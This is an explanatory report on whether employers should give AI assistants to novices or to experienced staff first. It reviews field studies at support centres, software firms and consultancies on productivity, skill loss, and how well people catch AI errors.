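# Giving AI assistants to novices or to experienced staff first, and the effect on human oversight

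## What the choice is and how oversight can be measured

An AI assistant suggests answers, text, code or findings to a worker, who decides what to do with them. Employers often introduce one to part of their workforce first, and they can choose that group based on expected gains in output, oversight or both. Oversight is needed because AI makes mistakes, and someone has to check its output and correct or reject the bad parts before they do harm. That checking depends on skills that novices are still building and that experienced staff may lose if AI takes over the work that keeps them in practice.

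Suppose a customer support manager must decide who first gets an AI assistant that reads each customer's message and proposes a reply. Four of the team's twenty-four members were competent at the job before AI arrived, and the other twenty joined within the past year and are still learning. The novices would probably gain more from the assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that the least experienced of 5,172 support workers tended to gain most. But when a proposed reply contains the wrong refund rule, a novice may not know the rule well enough to catch the error. The veterans know the rule, but they have less to gain from the tool and there are only four of them. Before considering seniority, the manager could also decide which tasks the assistant will be used for, how its replies will be checked, and how much staff will practise with the AI switched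 off.

### Three outcomes that come apart

The manager will probably judge the rollout by chats resolved per hour, since that figure is already on the dashboard. It measures current output, and a chat closed in four minutes with the wrong refund rule raises it as much as a correct one. Errors caught now are a separate outcome, and measuring them requires going back to look for the ones people missed. No weekly figure measures a third outcome, which is how many people will be able to catch errors in two or five years, when some of the four veterans have left.

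These outcomes can move in opposite directions within an afternoon. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same 30-minute data-science exercise and the same AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task itself and returns the result. The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using a dataset with no record of who had left. Given only the written brief, the agent builds a substitute for the missing record from some of the same columns it then uses to make the prediction. The model appears to be about 90% accurate or better, but that score is meaningless as a measure of how well it predicts who will leave.

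Participants with less data-science expertise submitted work that was 14.6% more complete on average, while the experts scored a little higher on validity, 59% against 50%. The gap was much wider on questions about what their own model did and what it was based on, where experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Two designers submitted complete work and scored zero on understanding it. In a sample of 20, the validity gap could easily be chance, and three of the eight experts also scored zero on understanding after leaving nearly everything to the agent. Still, which group a manager ranked higher would have depended on whether the manager measured finished work or the ability to defend it.

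### Why people miss AI's errors

To catch an error, a person has to look for it and has to know enough to recognise it. AI can weaken either one.

Automation bias, which is mostly a failure to check, means following a wrong automated suggestion (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). A support worker who sends the wrong refund rule because the assistant proposed it makes an error of commission. If the assistant also marks urgent messages, the worker makes an error of omission by passing over an unmarked message in which a customer describes a smoking battery. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of both errors from aviation and task monitoring, with automation that did not involve AI. It also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions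 when correcting took extra effort, so people who know the right answer may still leave a wrong suggestion uncorrected. An employer who audits only the suggestions that staff accepted will not find errors of omission.

Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance in someone who once had the skill. Unaided performance is how well a person does the task with AI switched off. Bengio and colleagues give the example of clinicians who, three months after AI support arrived, had become worse at finding tumours without it.

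Never-skilling is when novices fail to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught them. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* illustrates the idea with a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Fifty-two mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz minutes later, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap in debugging. Low scorers in the AI group had mostly delegated the work and used the AI's answers with little study, while high scorers asked it for explanations. Because the quiz was given the same day, it can show that the lesson did not stick, but not that the engineers would never acquire the skill.

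*AI In Dental Education*, drawing on an article in *Nature Medicine*, places never-skilling in formative training and deskilling among experienced clinicians, which is roughly the split between the twenty and the four. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes another hazard, mis-skilling, in which a person at any stage of a career learns AI's errors as if they were knowledge.

The two kinds of skill loss also need different measurements. An employer can detect deskilling by testing the same experienced workers before and after they start using AI. It can detect never-skilling only by comparing novices who learn with AI to similar novices who learn without it, because novices have no earlier skill to measure against. A company that gives the assistant to all its novices at once has no such comparison group.

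### Experience of what?

Studies define "experienced" differently. Some sort people by years of service. The trial in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), run at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, included 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. Ma and colleagues instead sorted people by self-reported skill at the task, which often differed from seniority. Five of their eleven senior staff counted as novices, and two of the nine juniors counted as experts.

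The distinction can reverse a finding. *Friend or Foe?*, a field study of medical chart coders, separated how much of a specific task workers had done from their seniority. Workers with more practice at the task benefited from AI, while senior workers gained less than their junior colleagues. The study attributed the smaller gain to senior workers' lower trust in AI, probably a result of their wider responsibilities, rather than to seniority itself. Taken alone, the finding on task practice could justify giving AI to experienced staff first, and the finding on seniority could justify starting with novices.

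Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, using an AI classifier to rate each user's expertise at the task, regardless of job title. An accountant who had never programmed could rate as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the advantage therefore came with intermediate skill, and further expertise added little. However, classifiers judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

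Some of the veterans' knowledge is codified in the refund policy or the product manual, and an assistant can supply it to anyone. The rest is tacit, such as a sense that something is wrong with a customer's story, and people gain it only by practice.

Experience with AI is separate from experience in the job. In its Economic Index report of March 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer got successful responses more often. The group that starts first also gains this experience first, so six months into a rollout that began with novices, a comparison of the two groups would mix up differences in their knowledge of the job with differences in their knowledge of the tool.

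### Counting the errors that get through

The catch rate is the share of AI's errors that a person notices and corrects. With it, the damage from imperfect oversight reduces to one line:

errors that get through = items × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the support team's assistant drafts 1,000 replies a week, 5% of them are wrong, and the staff catch 60% of the wrong ones. Then 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 20 wrong replies reach customers each week. If the assistant makes the team faster and the volume rises to 1,500, that number rises to 30, even though the staff still catch 60% of the errors. If the volume stays at 1,000 and the company buys an assistant with half the error rate, but the staff relax and catch only 20% of its errors, 20 wrong replies still reach customers.

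The formula is crude because it counts a misspelt name the same as a wrong dosage. It also leaves out the good suggestions that a nervous checker rejects and the mistakes people would have made without AI, so it cannot be used to decide whether to adopt the tool at all. It is adequate for comparing rollout orders, because the order changes who catches the mistakes.

The catch rate is the difficult term to measure, because errors that everyone missed don't show up in ordinary records until a customer complains. A practical solution is to plant a known number of errors. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", periodic exercises that an employer could use to monitor whether staff rely too heavily on AI. A drill with planted errors would measure the catch rate directly. Ma and colleagues did something similar after their main exercise. They switched the AI off, gave everyone the same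 flawed plan and the same flawed analysis, and recorded which flaws each person found. This isolates the ability to recognise an error, but it is weaker evidence of whether the same person would look for errors on a busy day. To measure that, an employer would have to plant errors in the normal flow of work without announcing them.

### From writing to checking

Alibaba's support operation went from testing an AI assistant to testing an AI agent within a year. In the trial of January and February 2024, the assistant showed its suggestions in an extra message box next to the usual tools, and the worker still conducted the chat. By August, the company was testing an agent that talked to the customer itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on that experiment, in which 302 workers supervised the agent on standardised requests, taking over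 if necessary, and continued to answer the harder ones themselves.

The agent handled 11,069 chats under this arrangement. A monitoring algorithm passed 52.7% of them back to the workers, usually because the request was beyond the agent's abilities. Workers chose to step in on another 12.3% before the algorithm flagged them. The remaining 35% ended without human involvement.

The 12.3% is a share of all chats, so it is not a catch rate. A catch rate would be a share of the chats that contained an error, and nobody had counted those. Some takeovers may also have been unnecessary. Customers rated chats that no human touched 0.858 points lower, on a five-point scale, than comparable chats that a person had handled, but they came back with the same problem no more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings more to the AI agent's manner than to unsolved problems. That is plausible,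 but the experiment had no independent check on whether the answers were right. The researchers also warn that workers who only supervise may become less able to understand customers' problems, which a 17-day experiment could not test.

In 2024, the AI agent at Alibaba could take on fewer than a tenth of the company's chats. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and office workers use them for data analysis and documents as well as code. In Anthropic's coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. The typical output was 3,200 words for users rated expert and 600 for novices, so the people best able to check the agent's work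 also had the most to read.

With an assistant, the support worker sees each proposed reply before it goes out and can compare it with what he or she would have written. An agent may make a mistake several steps before it produces a result that looks fine, like the meaningless accuracy score in the exercise by Ma and colleagues. To find the mistake, the checker has to reconstruct work that he or she did not do.

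### The missing trial

The clearest way to settle the question would be to give AI to novices first in some teams and to experienced staff first in others, then compare the results. Searches of the literature and trial registries up to December 2026 found no such trial, though a company may have run one without publishing the results.

*AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026), a trial registered in May, comes closest to comparing rollout to novices first with rollout to experienced staff first. A large technology firm randomly assigned its sales and support staff to work with or without a suite of AI tools, and the researchers plan to break the effects down by skill and tenure. The registry entry contains no results yet. Another registered experiment, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, will compare individuals and teams with and without AI.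 Neither experiment varies the order of rollout. Alibaba gave its assistant to a random subset of its newest workers, then to everybody the day after the trial ended, so no group of veterans had it first.

*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) treats AI for seniors and AI for juniors as separate choices, but only in a mathematical model of a firm. The firm does best when seniors use AI and juniors do not. The assumptions more or less guarantee this result, because once seniors have AI, giving it to juniors adds nothing to the firm's earnings and lowers juniors' chance of reaching senior level in each period from 35% to 30%. The model does not include errors, whether caught or missed.

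The evidence on order is indirect. It comes from studies designed to measure productivity, learning, or trust in a machine's advice. A trial that gives AI to randomly chosen individuals can show how much novices and veterans each gain, but not what happens to a team of twenty-four when only the four veterans or only the twenty novices have the tool, because the order also changes whom people ask for help and who receives whose work. A direct test would have to randomise whole teams, plant known errors in the AI's output, and switch the AI off a year or more later to see who can still do the job.

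## The case for giving AI to novices first

Supporters of starting with novices expect the largest gains among the newest staff, because the assistant gives them answers the best workers know and they have not had time to learn. A support worker in the second week of the job does not know most of the answers, so good suggestions can help a lot, while a colleague with five years' experience would have written much the same reply without them. Supporters therefore expect new staff to become useful sooner, which matters in a job that people leave quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year and that each departure costs American firms $10,000 to $20,000.

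The economist David Autor made a broader version of the argument in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024). *Generative AI in Action*, by the researchers behind the Alibaba trial, summarises his view as being that AI can spread expertise more widely and extend the range of middle-skill work. In the support team of twenty novices and four veterans, a newcomer with the assistant might answer the payroll-tax question that now goes to a veteran. That would relieve the veteran but leave the newcomer responsible for an answer that he or she could not have judged alone. Researchers have measured the relief to veterans far better than this effect on newcomers.

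### Who gained at the software company

Most of the case rests on one company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a Fortune 500 firm that sells business software to small companies. Its support staff, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A chat takes about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what is wrong. From autumn 2020 the firm introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, which suggested replies and linked to internal documents.

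The rollout was gradual because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and the contract capped the number of users, so people on the same team got the tool at different times. In October 2020 about 5% of an average team had it, and by January 2021 about 70% did. The researchers used these staggered start dates as a natural experiment. They compared the change in each worker's output after the assistant arrived with the change over the same months among workers who did not have it, adjusting for time in the job.

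On average, the assistant raised output by 0.30 resolved chats an hour, or 15%, from 1.97. Workers finished each chat 3.7 minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats resolved, 82% beforehand, hardly changed. Managers chose who got the tool first, and workers who eventually got it had already been resolving more chats than those who never got it. Comparing workers with their own past performance removes much of this selection bias. A randomised pilot with about 50 people had results in the same direction, though the researchers had no records of its control group and used other untreated staff for comparison.

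Gains were much larger for newer and less skilled workers than the average suggests. Workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more chats an hour, while those with more than a year in the job showed no detectable gain. The least skilled fifth, judged by past performance, resolved 36% more chats, and the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Each comparison held the other factor constant, so inexperience and low skill each predicted a larger gain.

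Suppose the manager of the twenty-four-person team can afford only four licences. If the team resembled this company's, giving the licences to four people in their first month would add 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 resolved chats an hour, or about 20 in a seven-hour day. Giving them to the four veterans would add roughly none.

The veterans' work might even get slightly worse. Resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts among the most skilled fifth of workers, and among those with more than a year in the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted these workers, or led them to send an adequate suggestion when they could have written something better. At first, workers with more than a year's experience followed 30% of suggestions, while those with under three months followed 37%. After five months, the two groups followed about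 the same share. The most skilled workers also came to rely on the assistant more, even though it helped them little.

The claim that new staff become useful sooner with an assistant comes from the same records. Everyone started at about 1.8 resolved chats an hour. Workers without the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from their first day took two months and passed 3 after five months. Attrition among workers with under six months in the job also fell by about 10 percentage points from 25%. That figure is less certain because the firm may have given the assistant to people it expected to keep.

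Customers asked for a manager almost 25% less often, from a baseline of about 6% of chats. The answers may have improved, or customers may have stopped asking because wrong answers now sounded more assured. In the second case, fewer of the novices' mistakes would reach experienced staff through these requests. The resolution rate did not fall among newer workers, which favours the first explanation, but nobody checked the answers themselves.

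### How the best workers' practice reaches newcomers

The company that built the assistant trained it on past chats, each labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The model could therefore learn which replies tended to come before a quick solution, including habits that no manual contained. For example, the best support workers ask more questions before they offer a fix, which takes a minute at the start but saves time otherwise spent solving the wrong problem. When a newcomer gets a vague complaint, the assistant suggests a question to ask.

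In the 2023 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the AI assistant passes on some of the best workers' tacit knowledge. They say this distinguishes generative AI from earlier office software, which could follow only the rules that programmers gave it.

Their evidence for this is suggestive. They scored how similar the chats of the strongest and weakest workers were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The score was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. For comparison, a worker's own chats from one month to the next scored 0.67. The weaker workers changed their writing more than the stronger ones did. Some of this convergence must be copying, since workers adopted 38% of the suggestions they saw, and a worker can send a good question that the assistant suggested without knowing when to ask it.

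The gains by type of problem also fit the idea of borrowed experience. Chats about the most common topics, payroll and account access, got about 10% shorter, and those about moderately rare topics got 14% shorter. Chats about the rarest topics got 11% shorter, probably because the model had few past chats to learn from. When the researchers controlled for how common a topic was overall, workers gained most on the problems they had personally met least often.

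Employers have another reason to leave the best workers without the assistant, because those workers' chats are used to train its next version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if top workers rely on suggestions, they will contribute fewer original solutions and the model will become worse at handling new problems. They saw no such decline during their study, but it covered only the first months of use. Still, four veterans who write their own replies would keep supplying new examples for an assistant used by the other twenty.

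### When the assistant went down

A worker who resolves more chats with AI may have learned something or may only be relying on the tool. To tell the difference, Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified major outages from the AI company's reports and looked at how long chats took while the assistant was down. In one outage, on the morning of 10 September 2020, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestion rose from the normal 30–40% to almost 100%.

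In ordinary periods, workers finished chats 10–15% faster than before they had the assistant. During outages, when they worked without it, they finished chats 15–25% faster than before, so on this measure they kept all of their gain. The higher figure doesn't mean that the tool slowed people down, since outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and customers may have brought different problems on those days.

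The pattern over time is better evidence of learning. During outages, workers who had used the assistant for one month were hardly faster than before adoption, but after three months of use they were clearly faster. Only workers who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month improved. Those who mostly did not follow them were no faster in an outage, even after long access to the tool. People may learn by trying a suggestion and watching how the customer reacts, but the study cannot rule out that those who followed the assistant's advice were better learners to begin with.

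The outage result is evidence that novices do more than pass on the assistant's words. The programmers who did worse on a quiz after learning an unfamiliar library with AI had only one session, while the customer service workers had months of similar chats and immediate feedback from customers. But the outage analysis measures only the length of chats, because the researchers could not tell whether an individual chat solved the customer's problem. A worker who had learned a wrong refund rule from the assistant would repeat it quickly and confidently during an outage, and the shorter chat would count as an improvement.

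An outage also can't show whether staff catch the AI's errors, because the assistant makes no suggestions while it is down. Staff who work faster unaided may be better at catching errors, since someone who knows the product better has more to check a suggestion against. They may also be in the habit of agreeing with the assistant, since the fastest learners were the ones who followed it most. The company could have distinguished between these possibilities by planting errors in the suggestions, but it did not.

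### The best newcomers at Alibaba

In the Alibaba trial, the company gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 new support workers, chosen at random rather than through a gradual rollout. For each chat, the assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and it stopped helping once the worker had proposed what to do. The chats lasted about eight minutes each and were shorter and more routine than the software company's. Workers handled two or three at once.

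The average effects were small. Workers identified the problem about three seconds sooner, whole chats became 1.1% shorter, and customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, 38%, did not change. The researchers then divided workers into fifths by the ratings they had received in the four weeks before the trial, and found that the effect of access differed greatly between these groups.

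| Workers by earlier ratings | Change in rating (1–5 scale) | Change in share of dissatisfied customers | Change in share returning within three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points | None detected |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | −5.1 points | None detected |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | −2.1 points | None detected |
| Fourth fifth | None detected | None detected | None detected |
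| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

The figures for the lowest and highest fifths need care, because four weeks of ratings will place some unlucky people in the lowest fifth and some lucky ones in the highest. Both groups would drift back towards the average even without AI. Comparing each fifth with its own control group removes this drift, but some would remain if the groups were mixed at all. If the fourth fifth's effect is counted as zero, the simple average of the five effects on ratings is 0.16, four times the overall effect. Unequal numbers of rated chats may explain the difference, but an employer should not plan on a gain of 0.8.

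Measures that were not used to sort the workers also support the decline among the best-rated. When these workers used the assistant, they replied more slowly in the later stages of a chat, after the assistant's part was over, and spent longer in other customers' chats. More of their customers came back within ten minutes. *Generative AI in Action* attributes these changes to disrupted routines, in which people who had been handling several chats smoothly now divided their attention differently. That explanation is plausible, though the increase in time spent in other chats is only weakly significant.

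The highest fifth were the best-rated newcomers, most of them four or five months into the job, so a novices-first rule would have given the assistant to the people whose work got worse. The researchers advise companies to fit the rollout to workers' skill and to let top performers decide whether to follow the assistant. For the twenty novices on the support team, that could mean checking after a month whose ratings had fallen.

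The trial also gives a rough indication of how these workers treated doubtful suggestions. The researchers compared the problem implied by each suggestion with the category that the worker recorded when the chat ended. The lowest fifth of workers adopted 40.4% of the suggestions that matched the category and 37.0% of those that did not. The highest fifth adopted 19.7% and 15.5% respectively. The best-rated workers used the tool less in general, and the researchers found no evidence that they were better at spotting its mistakes. A mismatch is an imperfect sign of an error, because the method relied on keywords and counted many vague suggestions as mismatches. Even so, gaps of only three or four points suggest that neither group distinguished well between good and bad suggestions.

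Alibaba surveyed its staff five months later, and 67% of the 834 who answered said they tended to follow the assistant at peak hours or under a heavy workload, compared with 28% for simple cases. If the answers are accurate, staff rely on the assistant most when they have the least time to check it.

### Programmers with the first coding assistants

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three company experiments with 4,867 software developers in total. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 manufacturer randomly varied who got GitHub Copilot, or when. In 2022 and 2023, when the experiments ran, Copilot was an advanced autocomplete that proposed the next lines as a developer typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests, which are bundles of changes that colleagues review before they enter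 the shared code. The standard error was 10 points, so the true average increase could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

Newer staff again gained more. Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, puts the increase at 27–39% for recent hires and junior developers and 8–13% for senior ones. This split rests on one of the three companies, because only Microsoft supplied data on tenure and rank. "Recent" meant below the median tenure at Microsoft, so a recent hire may have had ten years' experience elsewhere. By the end of the study period, 82% of the newer group had tried Copilot, compared with 72% of the longer-tenured group. InfoQ (2024), a software news site, reports that juniors were also more likely to accept the code it suggested.

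It is less clear whether they should have accepted the code, since Cui and colleagues never saw it. At Microsoft, reviewers approved about 10% more of what they were sent, which suggests that standards held, but at Accenture the rate of successful compilation fell by about 17%. Pull requests do have an advantage over support chats, because a colleague, often a more senior one, looks at the work before it takes effect. That colleague therefore does part of the oversight when a novice uses Copilot.

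The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a smaller study from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared 335 programmers in two departments that had a coding assistant with similar programmers in departments that did not. Those with at most a year's experience produced 67% more lines of code. The increase among more experienced programmers was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because departments differ in ways that matching cannot remove. Counting lines of code also makes a long, clumsy solution look more productive than a short one.

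The study is more useful for explaining why senior programmers gained less. Over eight weeks, people with under two years' experience asked the assistant for help about 900 times each, and those with more than five years about 450 times. Both groups accepted roughly 15–20% of its suggestions and spent about the same time reading each line. Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that seniors gained less because they used the tool less. If so, an employer could shrink the novices' advantage by persuading seniors to use it more. The support study gives a reason to doubt this, because its experienced workers came to follow the assistant as often as newcomers did and still gained almost nothing, though that may reflect a difference between the two jobs.

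### Codified work and older tools

The obvious objection is that these gains come from work that was already documented, done with tools now several generations old. Alibaba's support workers follow standard procedures that fix which remedies they may offer. The assistant helped them find the right procedure and phrase it well, and the share of customers who came back stayed the same. At the software company, the product and the questions about it changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where things change quickly, an assistant trained on old conversations may promote outdated practices. If the company changed its refund rule last month, the assistant may still suggest the old one, and a worker who joined last week would not know that the rule had changed.

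Supporters can answer part of this. Support work at the software company was not fully codified, and the assistant seems to have helped with diagnosis and tone as well as with looking things up. A wider review, *AI and jobs* (2025), also finds that gains in experiments are especially large among lower-skilled or less experienced workers. But the transfer of the best workers' habits depended on how the company built its assistant, using a large archive of chats with known outcomes and giving more weight to the best workers. An employer who buys a general-purpose assistant and adds nothing gets a tool that has no data on how the four veterans work. The older assistant also gave no suggestions on topics where it had too little data, which spared novices some of the suggestions they were least able to judge.

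Newer evidence on coding does not settle who gains most. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. Autocomplete raised the number of saved code changes by about 40%. Adding an AI agent that works alongside the developer raised the total increase to 140%, and adding one that works alone raised it to 180%. Less active developers gained more, but they are not necessarily novices, since a senior manager may also seldom write code. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and Demirer and colleagues attribute this smaller increase to the stages people still perform, such as reviewing the code.

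In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues found the opposite effect of experience. Most of them work at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, whose summary, *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, says that less experienced programmers used AI in 37% of their code and experienced ones in 27%. Yet the whole productivity gain, 3.6% by the end of 2024, came from the experienced programmers. This is hard to reconcile with the Microsoft figures, and it makes programming much less dependable evidence for starting with novices than customer service is.

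Another argument for starting with juniors is that they are more at ease with AI. One senior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) thought that some seniors steer these systems less well than "AI-native" juniors who began their careers with them. That is one person's impression, and being at ease with AI does little to protect against wrong answers. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) describes AI as close to compulsory for interns and junior developers, because some teams set deadlines that assume it. They may then adopt it before they know enough to evaluate its output.

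At Microsoft, newer and more junior developers had been more willing to try autocomplete, but the pattern has since reversed with AI agents that developers direct by typed instructions. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined the company's rollout of these agents and found that junior staff were less likely than mid-level colleagues to try Copilot's version, while senior staff were more likely to. One developer thought the agents suited experienced people, who can break a job into pieces and then review each result, and doubted that juniors who "don't know what they don't know" could use them as effectively.

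## The case for giving AI to experienced staff first

Supporters of starting with experienced staff want them to find out where the tool fails before others rely on it. In the support team, the four veterans, who already know the refund rules, would use the assistant for a few weeks and list its mistakes. The manager would then give the twenty novices the tool and the list. For this purpose, it matters little whether the veterans work faster.

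Supporters also expect the largest gains to shift from novices to experienced staff as AI agents replace assistants. When an agent does the whole task, the person still has to decide what to ask for, notice when the work goes wrong and judge the result. People who have done the job themselves should be better at this.

Experienced staff who use an AI assistant first can warn others about its failures only if they notice them. An experiment at a consulting firm shows how easily capable people can miss such failures.

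### The consultants and GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports on 758 staff of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that hires about 1% of applicants. The study appeared in a journal in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026), but the experiment dates from 2023 and used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do, which is uneven in that two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

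Every consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in writing prompts.

About half the consultants got work that GPT-4 could do well. They invented a shoe for a neglected market and took it through 18 steps, from the first ideas to a press release. The others advised the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its brands had the most potential. They were given a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the accompanying interview notes changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4, given only the instructions and the files, would get it wrong.

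| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: time spent | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand case: coherence of the advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants who had scored below the median on the baseline task gained most, though the upper half also gained a good deal. This resembles the customer support results, but even the weaker half of these consultants were highly skilled.

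Consultants with GPT-4 did worse on the brand case, where between 30% and 40% of them recommended the wrong brand, compared with about 15% of those working alone. The prompt training improved the shoe work but seemed to worsen the brand recommendations. The second effect is only weakly significant, but it is a reason not to assume that training people to use a tool also teaches them when to doubt it.

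The graders who scored the written advice for coherence did not know the right answer, and they gave higher marks to advice written with GPT-4 even when it recommended the wrong brand. A manager who usually spots weak analysis by its clumsy writing would lose that clue. This is a reason for managers to try AI before their juniors start sending them work made with it.

Greater experience did not clearly protect consultants from AI's harm to their accuracy. Those with more than a year at BCG were about 12 percentage points more likely than newer colleagues to get the brand case right, but access to AI lowered the chance of a right answer by 14 to 25 points. If the two effects add up, a longer-serving consultant with GPT-4 was no more likely to be right than a newcomer without it. The main analysis does not show whether AI harmed newcomers more, and the experiment could not test senior managers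 because all the participants were early in their careers.

These consultants were working in their own field, and their bonuses depended partly on doing well. A manager who has experienced staff try the assistant first therefore can't count on them to notice its mistakes during ordinary work, so they need some test cases with known answers.

Other experiments have had conflicting results on who does better with AI, and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* contrasts two of them. In law school exams, weaker students improved greatly with AI while stronger ones did worse. Among small-business owners in Kenya, stronger performers benefited from AI's advice, while weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it. One possible reason for the difference is that students in an exam are given the question, whereas business owners have to decide which advice suits their business.

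### Outsiders at IG Group

To judge AI's output, a person needs to know what good work looks like. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested how far AI can make up for lacking that knowledge. Rand (2026) describes the experiment in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. It took place at IG Group, a British online trading company that publishes articles on investing. The participants were 12 web analysts who write such articles, 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists. Each outlined and then wrote an article, some with the company's AI tools and some without.

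Without AI, the analysts' outlines were clearly better than everyone else's. With AI, the difference disappeared: the analysts averaged 4.12 out of 5, the marketing staff 4.18 and the technology specialists 4.05. For the articles themselves, the marketing staff with AI scored almost as well as the analysts, at 3.92 against 3.96, but the technology specialists scored only 3.42. Everyone saved time with AI, taking 22 minutes on average to write an article instead of 87.

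*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), by two researchers familiar with the experiment, explains the gap with interviews held afterwards. The technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse. They removed promotional language, cut articles below the length that works best for search engines, and deleted lines inviting readers to take the next step. One data scientist said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

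All of these people reviewed the AI's output, as employers who rely on human review as a safeguard ask them to. But they judged it by the standards of technical documentation, where brevity is a virtue. A newcomer to customer support might likewise delete a question from a suggested reply because it seems to waste the customer's time, even though the question is there to find the cause of the problem.

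The experiment measured distance between occupations, not years of service, so it supports the case for experienced staff only by analogy. A developer with twenty years' experience was still an outsider to marketing. A support worker in their eleventh month probably resembles IG's marketing staff, who knew what the articles were for, more than a support worker in their second week does. The groups were also small. The twelve analysts were split between those with AI and those without, so their averages come from only a few people.

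### Directing coding agents

The largest study to link job experience with the use of agents looked at users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that added an agent in November 2024. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago examined data on 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a summary in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. The pattern held after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority. But less experienced workers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions.

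LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports Sarkar's suggestion that agents may shift programming from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents". Experienced developers were slightly more likely to send a planning message before asking for code, and people who planned first accepted more of the resulting code. Better instructions would explain both findings.

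However, accepting code more often does not show that someone judges it better. Designers in the same data accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and few people would conclude that designers judge code better. They may have asked for simpler things or looked less closely, and the same could be true of the experienced developers. Sarkar did find that organisations with the agent merged 39% more code changes into their shared code, with no significant rise in the share they later undid. That comparison covered only 24 organisations with the agent and 8 without it, and it does not show whose changes were sound.

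In the exercise on predicting which employees would leave, Ma and colleagues found that experts more often broke the problem into parts, investigated the assumptions behind the analysis and steered the agent. Feng and Yun (2026) describe experienced developers who keep control by delegating in detail, while novices struggle between relying on AI too much and avoiding it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) surveyed 99 experienced developers about what they value when they use agents. Sixty-seven mentioned qualities of the software, such as correctness and readability, and 35 mentioned getting work done faster. These stated priorities may differ from what the developers check when they are busy.

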